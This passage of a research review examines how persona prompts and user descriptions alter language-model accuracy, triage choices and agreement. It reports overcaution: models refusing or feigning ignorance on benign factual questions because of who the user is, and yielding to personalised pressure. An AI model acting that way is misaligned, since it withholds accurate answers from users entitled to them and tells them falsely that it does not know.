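There is better evidence that the two added turns lowered card-game scores in general. Of the 18 scores under race and origin roles, 17 are below the baseline, and the average shift is −11 points for GPT-4o-mini, −12 for DeepSeek-V3 and −14 for Qwen3. This isn't conclusive either, because all six roles for a model share one baseline, and a baseline that was high by chance would make all six look bad. But it would be a fair coincidence if that had happened for all three models.

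If the general drop is real, identity may not be the cause. The baseline has no prefix at all, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of being "from Africa" from the effect of any opening exchange. For example, the scripted reply invites a question, which may lead the model to chat when the game requires a move in a strict format. In AgentBench, an agent loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts. A control prefix such as "From now on, you are a helpful assistant" would have tested whether any opening exchange lowers scores. The results also give little reason to attribute the drop to any particular identity. Playing a White person raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 6 points and lowered Qwen3's by 24.

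A paired test would make better use of the same data. Each agent attempted the same household tasks with and without a role, so the researchers could count how many tasks changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way. McNemar's test compares those two counts, which is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores when most results don't change. To reach the usual 5% significance level, at least six tasks must change in one direction with none in the other, a change of 12 points on ALFWorld. The largest change Cao and colleagues report there is 14 points, or a net seven tasks, which would be significant only if no more than one task went the other way.

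Pairing helps less in the card game, where luck varies between games, so each role needs repeated runs. About 250 games per role would reduce the standard error of a difference to 3 points, and the same number with a neutral prefix would show what identity adds.

### Names, favourite colours and expertise

*Principled Personas* uses far more data. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions. Besides robustness, they measured expertise advantage and fidelity. Expertise advantage is how much an expert role improves performance over no role on tasks in the expert's own field. Fidelity is how closely performance follows relevant attributes of the role, such as education.

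The robustness tests used twelve names and six favourite colours. A role might consist only of "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". Depending on the model, these irrelevant details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the worst drops were almost 30 points. Larger models were not significantly more robust. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest tested, was affected by colours on 59% of tasks.

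The lower end of that range may be mostly chance. The robustness score uses the worst role in each set, and the worst of six colours will often look bad by luck. If each colour had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the test made no allowance for picking the worst, about 14% of tasks would show a significant drop even in a perfectly robust model. With twelve names, the figure would be about 26%. This kind of chance can't account for 59%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression to the results for all the roles, not just the worst, and found that names and colours lowered performance on average.

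On 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, performance was better with every irrelevant role in a set (for example, each of six favourite colours) than with no role. These details have no obvious bearing on the tasks, so adding a sentence of this kind to the prompt probably helped regardless of its content.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing the expected and actual rankings of roles by performance. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the expected order minus the share in the reverse order. For example, six levels of education form 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order and three are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

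The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the education ranking on 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. A larger model playing an uneducated person is therefore more likely to get questions wrong as part of the role, perhaps deliberately. This is useful in a simulation, but a developer who gives a tutor a humble background to make it sound friendly may also make it less accurate.

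### Whether expert roles help

In *Principled Personas*, expert roles improved performance or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Simple roles such as "expert in math" brought no significant average gain. More specific roles, which another model wrote for each question, did slightly better, and each step toward a narrower specialism added about 0.8 points. But with the narrowest experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

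These specific roles may help partly because they hint at the topic. For one question, the role was an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which identifies the kind of mathematics involved. A plain note about the topic might have helped as much, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test one.

In a 2024 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth found the benefits equally unreliable, even when the expert role matched the subject. They ranked roles by the average accuracy of seven models on an exam covering 57 subjects. On the exam as a whole, models did best with no role. On questions within an expert's own specialty, the best expert role beat no role in law, computer science and psychology, but not in health. In law and computer science, however, the average expert role still ranked below no role.

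*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that an expert role can appear to help a medical model with one group of patients and fail with another. The study gave five medical language models a one-sentence role as an emergency physician or emergency nurse. The models then decided whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The test covered 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases.

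The emergency roles raised accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 points and lowered it on routine cases by about 10, although the abstract describes the gains and losses as comparable. Unlike Cao and colleagues, Abdullahi and colleagues used McNemar's test on matched cases, and they found several significant effects.

Medical roles made models classify more cases as emergencies, by up to 21 percentage points. If a role makes a model send more borderline patients to the emergency department, the model's accuracy rises among patients who are having strokes and falls among patients with colds, even if the role doesn't improve its medical ability. Abdullahi and colleagues didn't test a family doctor role, which might have shifted decisions the other way.

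Adding a temperament to the emergency physician had inconsistent effects. One 72-billion-parameter model called more cases emergencies as a "cautious" physician than as a "bold" one (72% against 69%), as one might expect, but MedGemma-27B called fewer (85% against 87%). A developer who writes "be cautious" into a role can't assume that the model will make safer choices.

Medical roles also affected how safe the answers seemed. On a separate set of questions from patients, three clinicians compared pairs of answers, one written under a medical role and one without. When they were at least 50% confident, they judged the medical-role answer safer 77.5% of the time. The clinicians were also authors of the paper, and they saw only cases on which three AI judges had agreed, so the figure may not hold for ordinary answers. They had little confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about the quality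 of the models' reasoning.

### Roles that describe a way of deciding

Unlike a name or a favourite colour, a role such as "aggressive player" gives a model a reason to decide differently. This section is about whether the model's decisions follow the role description.

*Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how assigned roles affect a model's chess moves. The model chose a move in each of 199 positions under a neutral prompt and under three roles: aggressive, defensive, and a beginner concerned mainly with capturing pieces. Fixed positions make the choices easier to compare than full games, where one early difference changes the positions that follow. A simple chess program rated the moves by looking four moves ahead, two by each player.

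Assigning the model a role changed most of its moves. It chose the same move as under the neutral prompt in 26% of positions in the aggressive role, 29.5% in the beginner role and 17% in the defensive role. It played best in the defensive role, with 70.5% of its moves rated best or good. In the aggressive role, it attacked more but played less accurately than under the neutral prompt.

These figures overstate the effect of the roles if the model also chose different moves when given the same prompt. The study made 800 calls, about one per position for each prompt, so there was no second neutral run to show how often the neutral prompt would produce the same move again. The program that judged the moves may also have affected the ranking of the roles. It looks only four moves ahead, so it detects a lost piece but can miss the value of a long attack, which would favour defensive play.

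In another strategy game, stating a role did very little by itself. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, built a game of world conquest similar to Risk. Before each game, the model set priorities, such as how much to favour attacking the strongest player, and a program used them to pick moves. When the model read a description of a person and set the priorities directly, they were much the same whoever was described. When it first answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turned the answers into priorities, the priorities differed more between people and the strategic thinkers played better. The model could evidently infer something about how these people would think, but didn't apply it to the game without the questionnaire and formula.

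The largest effects in recent models come from a medical simulation in *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, October 2026). Seven AI agents acted as a hospital department and discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a disease in which the spine compresses the spinal cord in the neck. One agent chaired the discussion and made the final decision. The patient reports were the same in every run, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed. The main experiment used DeepSeek V4 Pro for both of these agents.

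A chair assigned no particular style decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. The rate was 93% for an autocratic chair and 2% for an avoidant one. A consultative chair's rate, 52%, was not significantly different from the neutral chair's. Under every role, the chair planned surgery eventually in at least 88% of runs, so the roles mainly changed whether it ordered more tests first.

These roles contained explicit instructions, such as to decide quickly or look for further evidence, so much of the effect is simply the model following them. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that described only character. The avoidant chair was anxious and afraid of blame, and the autocratic chair's self-esteem depended on being right. Neither description mentioned surgery, tests or patients' families. The autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs, and the avoidant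 chair in 15%. Descriptions of temperament alone preserved 57% of the first effect and 76% of the second.

Giving the model an autocratic character did not produce all the behavior that explicit rules did. An autocratic chair with explicit rules often left out a backup plan and ignored more of the warning signs in a case. A chair with only an autocratic character always included a backup plan and ignored no more warning signs than the neutral chair.

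The strong roles also made the department look more reliable. Three runs on the same case all gave the same decision in 50% of cases with the neutral chair, 85% with the autocratic chair and 90% with the avoidant chair. Some clinical AI systems use agreement of this kind as a measure of reliability. But a chair that almost always operates will agree with itself whatever the case. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each decision, the chance that three unrelated runs all agree is

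p₁³ + p₂³ + …

The autocratic chair operated immediately in 56 of 60 runs and ordered tests in the other four, so three of its decisions would all match by chance about 81% of the time (0.933³ + 0.067³). The actual figure was barely higher, at 85%. For the neutral chair, chance would give 25%, and the actual figure was 50%. Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, did not rise under either strong role. Bai and colleagues describe this as trading noise for bias, meaning that decisions that ought to be the same scatter less but all shift in one direction.

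In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. In the published report, the real patient had that operation, continued to get worse, and needed a shunt a year later to drain the fluid. Anyone who took the autocratic chair's consistency for confidence in the diagnosis would have been misled.

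Bai and colleagues don't claim that any chair was right more often, because the treatment each patient received was one team's choice and experts disagree about mild cases. They repeated the experiment on ten cases with GPT-5.6 Terra as chair and deputy. The autocratic role raised the rate of immediate surgery by 30 percentage points (three cases), and the avoidant role lowered it by 50 (five cases). They ran each case only once, so the second model's results support the direction of the effects better than their size.

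Not every role changes a recent model's decisions. Bai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stifini and colleagues in which GPT-5 simulated a meeting of cancer specialists. Giving it specialist roles changed its language but not its decisions. The results may differ because "anxious" and "autocratic" imply something about when to act, while a specialist's title doesn't. Roles also had more room to change decisions in the spinal cases, because the neutral chair often couldn't settle on one answer.

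## Descriptions of the user and factual accuracy

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether models still answer factual questions correctly when users describe themselves first. They put a short first-person description of the user before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. Role-play might explain a wrong answer from a model told to play an uneducated farmer, but it can't explain one here, because the description is of the user.

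### How the test worked

The questions came from five existing sets:

- SimpleQA, short factual questions, most of which the tested models got wrong
- PubMedQA, questions about biomedical research with the answer yes, no or maybe
- GPQA, multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry
- TabFact, statements to check against a table from Wikipedia
- TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions

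Akpinar and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each set, except GPQA, where they used all 448, and kept those that two classifiers both marked as objective. One classifier was trained on human-labelled questions, and the other was Claude Sonnet 3.5. The filter removed 19% of PubMedQA and at most 2% of any other set, leaving 4,222 questions. (The paper lists 895 questions for TabFact, but its percentages fit 995.) The filter excludes matters of opinion but doesn't guarantee that every official answer is right.

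The main comparison used matched descriptions, which fit someone likely to ask the question, and unrelated ones, drawn at random from Persona Hub, a collection of descriptions compiled automatically from web data. For a question about where Jürgen Aschoff attended university to study medicine, the matched user was a trainee chronobiologist (someone who studies biological rhythms) writing a thesis on the field's pioneers, and the unrelated user was an aspiring shipbroker.

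### Unrelated and matched descriptions

The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when an unrelated description came before the question.

| Model | SimpleQA | PubMedQA | GPQA | TabFact | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | −7.1 | −22.1 | −3.6 | +1.2 | −27.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | −2.7 | −9.0 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | −0.1 | −9.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
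| Llama 3.2 | −0.5 | −8.0 | +0.7 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.8 | −3.3 | −2.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

When prompts included unrelated descriptions of the user, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3, the oldest of the Claude models, fell from 40.17% to 18.05% on PubMedQA and from 87.6% to 59.97% on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lost half a point and DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.31% with and without the descriptions. Across all models and questions, the descriptions caused a net loss of about 990 correct answers out of some 25,000, more than half of them from Sonnet 3.

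PubMedQA is the only set on which every model got significantly worse. Five of the other 24 changes are also significant losses, which is more than chance would produce. None is on GPQA, the set that requires the most scientific reasoning, but GPQA has only 439 questions after filtering, so a loss of two or three points could easily fail to reach significance.

Matched descriptions sometimes raised accuracy. On PubMedQA, they lifted Sonnet 3 to 47.59%, Haiku 3.5 from 44.99% to 48.21%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 45.12% to 47.84%, all significant gains. Elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. Llama 3.2 gained 3 points on TriviaQA and lost 4 on TabFact. Because matched and unrelated descriptions had different effects, the extra sentence in the prompt is unlikely to explain the large losses by itself.

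### Sceptical, credulous and hostile users

Akpinar and colleagues tested the three Claude models with more specific descriptions of the user, all related to the topic of the question. They varied the user's authority (for example, a senior specialist, a graduate student or a high-school student), reading level, and readiness to believe what they read. They also included a hostile user, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks powerful institutions have falsified historical records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

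| Questions | Model | No description | Beginning reader | Sceptical | Credulous | Hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | Sonnet 3 | 12.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| SimpleQA | Haiku 3.5 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| SimpleQA | Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 30.1 |
| PubMedQA | Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 29.4 | 25.8 |
| PubMedQA | Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 37.2 | 34.5 | 45.4 |
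| PubMedQA | Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| TriviaQA | Sonnet 3 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 49.4 | 42.0 |
| TriviaQA | Haiku 3.5 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| TriviaQA | Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 92.4 |

Sonnet 3.5 looked robust to unrelated descriptions on SimpleQA, but its accuracy fell from 31.53% to 14.5% for credulous users. Accuracy was almost as low for sceptical users, which suggests that the drop was not simply a result of the model taking less care with credulous users.

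A possible explanation is that both descriptions draw attention to whether the model can support its answer. The sceptic in the Aschoff example accepts no claim without primary sources and official university records, and a model that can't produce them may say that it isn't sure. That would also fit the results on TriviaQA, where Sonnet 3.5 can answer most of the questions and lost little accuracy with either user. The loss for credulous users is harder to defend, but if this explanation is right, part of the loss for sceptics is defensible, because a user who demands documents has indicated what she will accept as an answer.

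Sonnet 3 often lectured credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering. Akpinar and colleagues report that Sonnet 3.5 did this much less, but its better tone didn't restore its accuracy on SimpleQA.

Beginning readers also got worse answers from the Sonnet models, which sometimes steered them towards simpler material. Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on GPQA fell from 54.67% to 48.52% for these users.

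The user's level of authority had no consistent effect on accuracy. Sonnet 3 did better on GPQA for users described as senior experts than for those described as school students (37.8% against 33.0%), but worse on TriviaQA (84.2% against 86.2%). Sonnet 3.5 showed no significant difference between levels of authority on any dataset.

Comparisons between models are less reliable here than for unrelated descriptions, because each tested model wrote its own descriptions. Sonnet 3 may have made its credulous users sound more gullible than Sonnet 3.5 did.

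### What the models did instead of answering

To find out why accuracy changed, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a model was right with no description and wrong with an unrelated description, or possibly the reverse. One author developed labels with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which then applied them to the cases.

| Behaviour | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims not to know the answer | 868 | A retiree who helps preserve Salvation Army records asks whether knee strength and walking ability are related in Parkinson's disease. The model says it lacks the expertise. |
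| Notes that the question doesn't fit the user | 565 | A Colombian swimmer asks which boat builder invented the hovercraft. The model remarks that this seems unrelated to swimming. |
| Withholds knowledge because of the user's supposed intent | 229 | The model takes the retiree's question about Parkinson's disease for a request for medical advice. |
| Refuses because the question is irrelevant to the user | 206 | The swimmer never learns who invented the hovercraft. |
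| Refuses because of the user's traits | 65 | A safecracker asks which country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model says it can't help with illegal activities. |
| Takes on the user's identity | 35 | An orthodontist asks which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. The model replies that, as an orthodontist, it knows about dentistry. |

In another 33 cases, the model turned the conversation to ethical issues in the user's line of work.

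The paper has four worked examples for these behaviours, so the retiree and the swimmer each illustrate two. The retiree is a weak illustration of withheld knowledge, because the model's reply mentions only its own lack of training. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) has a clearer example. With no user description, Claude Opus correctly answered a school science question about which bombs release much more of their energy as heat (nuclear bombs). When the user was described as a Russian villager with little schooling, it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

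The counts don't show what share of the lost answers each behaviour caused. They add up to 2,001, which looks like one label per case, but Akpinar and colleagues say that some labels overlap. They also don't say whether the sample includes cases in which the description turned a wrong answer into a right one. If they sampled changes in both directions, it must include many such gains, because a net loss of 990 answers across 2,000 changes means about 1,495 losses and 505 gains, and a larger pool of changes would contain a higher proportion of gains. The 868 claims of ignorance would then make up well over 43% of the losses.

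### Refusals and faulty reasoning

In all four worked examples, the model gives no answer at all. It doesn't name the wrong river or credit the hovercraft to the wrong inventor. Yet the accuracy score treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, so a fall in accuracy can mean two quite different things:

accuracy = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

A description of the user can make a model answer fewer questions, or make the answers it does give less accurate. Only the second effect suggests that the description interfered with the model's reasoning or recall. This distinction also matters for the early work on assigned roles, where many of GPT-3.5's errors were refusals.

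Sonnet 3's result on PubMedQA probably includes many refusals. The model got 18% of the questions right, while random guessing among yes, no and maybe would get about a third. If its answers had stayed as good as they were without a description, it would have had to leave 55% of the questions unanswered to score that low. Answering "maybe" very often could also push the score below a third, if "maybe" is seldom correct. Akpinar and colleagues don't report how many questions went unanswered, so we can't tell from their data which of these happened.

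On hard questions, a model can even score lower and serve the user better. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 315 right. When the user is described as credulous, it becomes more cautious, answers only 250 and gets 145 right. Its accuracy falls from 31.5% to 14.5%, about the same drop as Sonnet 3.5's on SimpleQA, but its wrong answers fall from 685 to 105. A credulous user might be better off with the more cautious model. The published scores don't show whether Sonnet 3.5 behaved like this or just made more mistakes.

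Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted refusals separately and found that the three models they tested failed in different ways. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, each preceded by a user's short autobiography.

Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no autobiography. For the five such users whose accuracy scores were published, the model's accuracy was on average about 11 points lower. The extra refusals could account for up to about two thirds of that loss, and the rest must come from wrong answers. This estimate is rough because the refusal rate also covers at least one user whose accuracy appears only in a chart.

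GPT-4 almost never refused, so the 2 to 3 points it lost on the science questions for six users with little education must come from wrong answers. A separate pair of autobiographies of less educated users produced no significant change in GPT-4, so the effect depended on more than the user's schooling.

Llama 3's results show how much the wording of a description can matter. The model scored 89% and 90% on the science questions for two highly educated Americans whose autobiographies were based on real PhD students' web pages, but 67% for a third, whom the researchers invented. It refused very few questions, so it must have given the third user many more wrong answers. With only one description of each kind of user, researchers could easily have attributed that gap to education or nationality.

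The difference between refusals and wrong answers also matters to users. Someone who gets a refusal knows she has no answer and can ask again without mentioning her job, whereas a wrong answer gives her no sign that she should. A false claim of ignorance falls between the two, because she knows she has no answer but may conclude that the model can't provide one and give up.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) recommends scoring requests for clarification separately from answers and refusals. In its tests, when a factual question was missing the person or thing it referred to, five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Asking was the right response to those questions, but it is a failure when the question is clear, as when the swimmer asked about the hovercraft and the model invited him to rephrase.

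### Hints in matched descriptions

Matched descriptions may improve accuracy simply because they contain hints. When the question was where Aschoff studied medicine, one of the generated users was a graduate student interested in chronobiology research "in German universities". Another was preparing a review of work in mid-century Germany. Neither description includes the right university, but they indicate who Aschoff was and suggest a country.

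Akpinar and colleagues don't report checking for such hints. If the model that wrote the descriptions saw only the questions, it couldn't have added knowledge it didn't already have. But recalling a related fact first could still have helped it answer.

The results show little sign of large leaks. Hints should help most on SimpleQA, where a country or a field narrows down the answer. Yet the biggest gain there, for Sonnet 3.5, was under 3 points and not significant. The significant gains on PubMedQA might come from descriptions that presuppose a finding. Describing the user as a physiotherapist "who has seen strength training help patients walk" would suggest that the answer to the question about Parkinson's disease is yes.

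Matched descriptions could also have made the models less likely to refuse. A model that often refuses to give a stranger medical information may give it to a researcher. This would be the opposite of the refusal the retiree received, and it would raise the score without any hint or improvement in reasoning. An experiment could separate these explanations by pairing each question with a description taken from a different question on the same subject. This would remove most of any hint about the answer, while the user would still sound like a researcher.

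### The objectivity instruction

All the main results come from models given a system prompt meant to reduce the problem. It described each model as "an objective question-answering assistant" that should answer accurately, clearly and concisely. In an earlier comparison on the Claude models, this instruction generally made accuracy more stable, so a product without a similar instruction could have larger losses than those above.

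Akpinar and colleagues say the instruction explicitly tells the model to put facts ahead of information about the user, but it doesn't mention the user. A model could follow it exactly and still decide that an accurate reply to a swimmer shouldn't cover hovercraft. The instruction may also have shaped some of the refusals. In the hovercraft case, the model described itself as an assistant "focused on providing factual information" just before saying that it had no relevant knowledge.

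### Newer models

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The oldest Claude model, Sonnet 3, lost far more accuracy than its successors, so the size of its losses is weak evidence about current systems.

The closest later study is *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). Wang, Wu and colleagues gave models a user profile with ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state, and asked questions whose answers don't depend on the user. The questions included school mathematics, common-sense reasoning and exam questions in many subjects. Across Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%.

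The profiles had a much larger effect on how the models presented their answers. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100, where 100 means no needless reference to the user. With a profile, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 97 and GPT-5.4 scored 86, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. Scores without a profile were near-perfect, but this means little because the models had nothing to refer to. Six people checked a sample of the scoring model's scores and reasons, and agreed with about 90% of them.

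A retired police officer asked what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then compared GDP with the crime statistics that show how safe a city is. When a teaching assistant who had inherited some money asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered condolences on the death of his grandparent. These replies are tactless or padded, but their facts can still be right. Haiku 4.5 mentioned the user's profile very often but lost at most 4.3% of its accuracy, so most of these mentions can't have made its answers wrong.

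Wang and colleagues report an average degradation of 45.9% from irrelevant personalisation, but their introduction conflates this figure with the loss of accuracy on reasoning tests. The figure is the average fall in the score for needless references when the models had both a profile and retrieved memories, not a fall in the number of questions they answered correctly.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, a stated identity affected the length of the five models' answers but didn't weaken their safety warnings. In the finance experiments on recent models, neutral details about the user did little harm on one set of questions but clearly lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on the other.

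These results do not show that newer models are free of the problem Akpinar and colleagues found. Apart from Sonnet 3, the models in that study lost the most accuracy on questions about medical research and, in Sonnet 3.5's case, on obscure facts requested by sceptical or credulous users. Wang and colleagues' accuracy tests used neither kind of question. The answer to a school mathematics question also carries little risk, whatever the user does with it, so a model that refuses to answer the retiree's question about Parkinson's disease might still solve his mathematics problems.

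## Descriptions of a relationship

A chatbot can come to act as someone's friend in several ways. The prompt can state the relationship, as in "You and I have been friends for years". The conversation can put the model in a role without naming it, as when a user asks for advice or invites a debate. The developer can also train the model to sound warm with everybody. Only the first two are effects of the prompt and could come from an outsider's text, because training changes the model itself.

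*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cues to matter. When an employee flatters a manager, the employee's known rank and their history together limit how far the flattery goes. A chatbot has no settled status. Users may treat it as an assistant, an expert or a confidant, and may switch between these within one conversation.

### Advisers and peers

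Kelley and Riedl published the main study of conversational position in March 2026. They tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, on five datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Model's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal advice questions from Reddit | 250 | Adviser |
| Moral judgements from a Reddit forum, all cases where the top comment blamed the user | 250 | Adviser |
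| Debates on topics such as biofuel | 100 | Peer |
| Conflicts between a user's long-term goal and immediate preference | 250 | Peer |
| Philosophy and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam | 999 | None (control) |

GPT-4o wrote 500 descriptions of fictional users, each 100 to 150 words long, from random combinations of age, gender, education, employment, income, personality and intelligence. The researchers compared each model's replies with and without a randomly chosen description. The added text described the user, while the task set the relationship. They tested whether a user description affects a model acting as an adviser differently from one acting as a peer.

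They measured affective alignment (tone) separately from epistemic alignment (beliefs), which included accepting the user's view of a problem. A doctor who sympathises with a patient's fear of a vaccine but doesn't agree that the vaccine is dangerous shows only affective alignment.

For the three single-reply tasks, GPT-4o-mini read both replies and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it chose the reply written with a user description. A score of 50 means the description made no difference.

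| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional validation | 65.8 | 63.8 | – |
| Hedging | 70.0 | 68.3 | – |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8 | 50.9 | – |
| Blame placed on the user | – | 50.3 | – |
| Openness to the user's position | – | – | 70.4 |

These figures measure how often the replies differed in one direction, but not by how much. A description that made every reply slightly softer would score 100.

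In personal advice, user descriptions made the models gentler, but eight of the nine also accepted the user's framing of the problem significantly less often. In moral judgement, the models were gentler but blamed the user about as much as they did without a description. In the debates, the description made the model more open to the user both when the user said "I strongly agree" with the model's argument (68.1%) and when the user said "I strongly disagree" (72.6%).

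Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and less independent when it acts as a peer. Northeastern University (2026), where both work, summarised the practical lesson as "Keep it professional".

### Ten rounds of argument

Kelley and Riedl also ran longer conversations in which one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position against another copy's challenges for ten rounds. The challenges were generic, personalised or heavily personalised. In the personalised condition, the defender saw a description of its opponent. In the heavily personalised condition, the challenger also built its arguments from invented experiences, family ties and emotional stakes.

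The results are coefficients from a logistic regression, which convert to odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of abandoning the position are twice as high as with generic challenges.

| Condition | Coefficient, debate | Odds ratio | Coefficient, goals | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | −0.49 (p = 0.07) | 0.6 | −0.04 (p = 0.85) | 1.0 |
| Heavily personalised | 0.87 (p < 0.001) | 2.4 | 1.53 (p < 0.001) | 4.6 |

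If 10% of defenders had reversed their position by a given round under generic challenges, these ratios would imply about 21% under heavily personalised challenges in the debates and 34% in the goal conversations, where a reversal means favouring the user's immediate preference over the long-term goal. A single ratio may not fit all ten rounds, because the regression also lets each condition's effect change from round to round. Kelley and Riedl don't report the terms for that change.

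Telling the defender who its opponent was did not alone make it give way more often. If anything, it gave way less in the debates. The heavily personalised challenges had an effect, but they contained different arguments from the generic ones, so the two don't form a counterfactual pair. For example, a story about a farmer who lost his land to biofuel crops is partly a personal appeal and partly evidence.

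A reversal in these debates isn't always a failure. The researchers assigned the defender its position and told it that it could reconsider if the challenger's arguments were compelling. One assigned position was that entrepreneurship is inherently beneficial to society, and a sensible debater might well qualify that claim after ten rounds.

### Whether the position explains the results

Kelley and Riedl explain their findings with a distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955. Informational influence means treating what other people say as evidence about the world, while normative influence means going along with people to meet their expectations. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models learn both patterns from human text. An adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, which can justify disagreement, while a peer uses them to preserve common ground,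 which makes disagreement harder.

The results only partly fit this. User descriptions did not make the models more independent in moral judgement, which is one of the two adviser tasks. The goal conversations count as a peer task, but their prompt described the model as designed to help a client reach a goal, which sounds like an adviser's job. Heavily personalised challenges had their largest effect in this task, so if it belongs with the adviser tasks, models give way as advisers too.

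The measures also differ between tasks. In the debates, GPT-4o-mini was told to count a reply as more open if it hedged more, asked more questions and asserted less. In the advice tasks, hedging counts as affective alignment. The debate score of 70.4% is almost the same as the hedging scores of 70.0% and 68.3%, so user descriptions may simply have softened the models' wording to a similar degree in both kinds of task.

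Some of the model's apparent extra independence in personal advice may be the needless personalisation that Wang and colleagues measured. Without a description, the model saw only a short question, such as how someone can avoid regretting large purchases, so it had no personality to discuss. When a description was included, a reply that traced the regret to the user's impulsiveness would probably count as challenging her framing, even though the researchers had picked her personality at random.

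GPT-4o-mini's choices are another source of uncertainty, because Kelley and Riedl rely on earlier research to claim that language model judges agree with people. They randomised the order of the two replies, which dealt with one known bias, a preference for whichever comes first. But a reply that mentions the user's job or temperament still reveals which condition it came from.

A cleaner test would keep the user's message fixed and change only the model's position. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) comes close, comparing friend-style and therapist-style prompts on the same messages from people in distress. Both made the model more soothing than its default. As a friend, the model endorsed the user's view of the situation more and offered fewer new ways of seeing it, while as a therapist it did the opposite. This supports Kelley and Riedl's general idea, since the task was the same for both.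 However, reframing is a standard part of therapy, so the model may have been imitating a profession rather than responding to a relationship.

### Robustness checks and the exam control

Kelley and Riedl tested whether the extra words alone could explain the debate results, again with Qwen3 235B. They replaced the user description with a 136-word passage about Washington, DC, and also tried several versions of the description. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reply with the added text was more open.

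| Text added | User agrees | User disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage about Washington, DC | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Demographic details only | 74.3 | 83.5 |
| Full description, third person | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Full description, first person | 78.5 | 84.5 |

The passage about Washington had no significant effect, so length doesn't explain the effect of the description. In the table, one or two sentences giving age, gender, education, employment and income had nearly the same effect as the full description when the user disagreed. This contradicts the abstract, which also rules out "demographic information alone" as an explanation.

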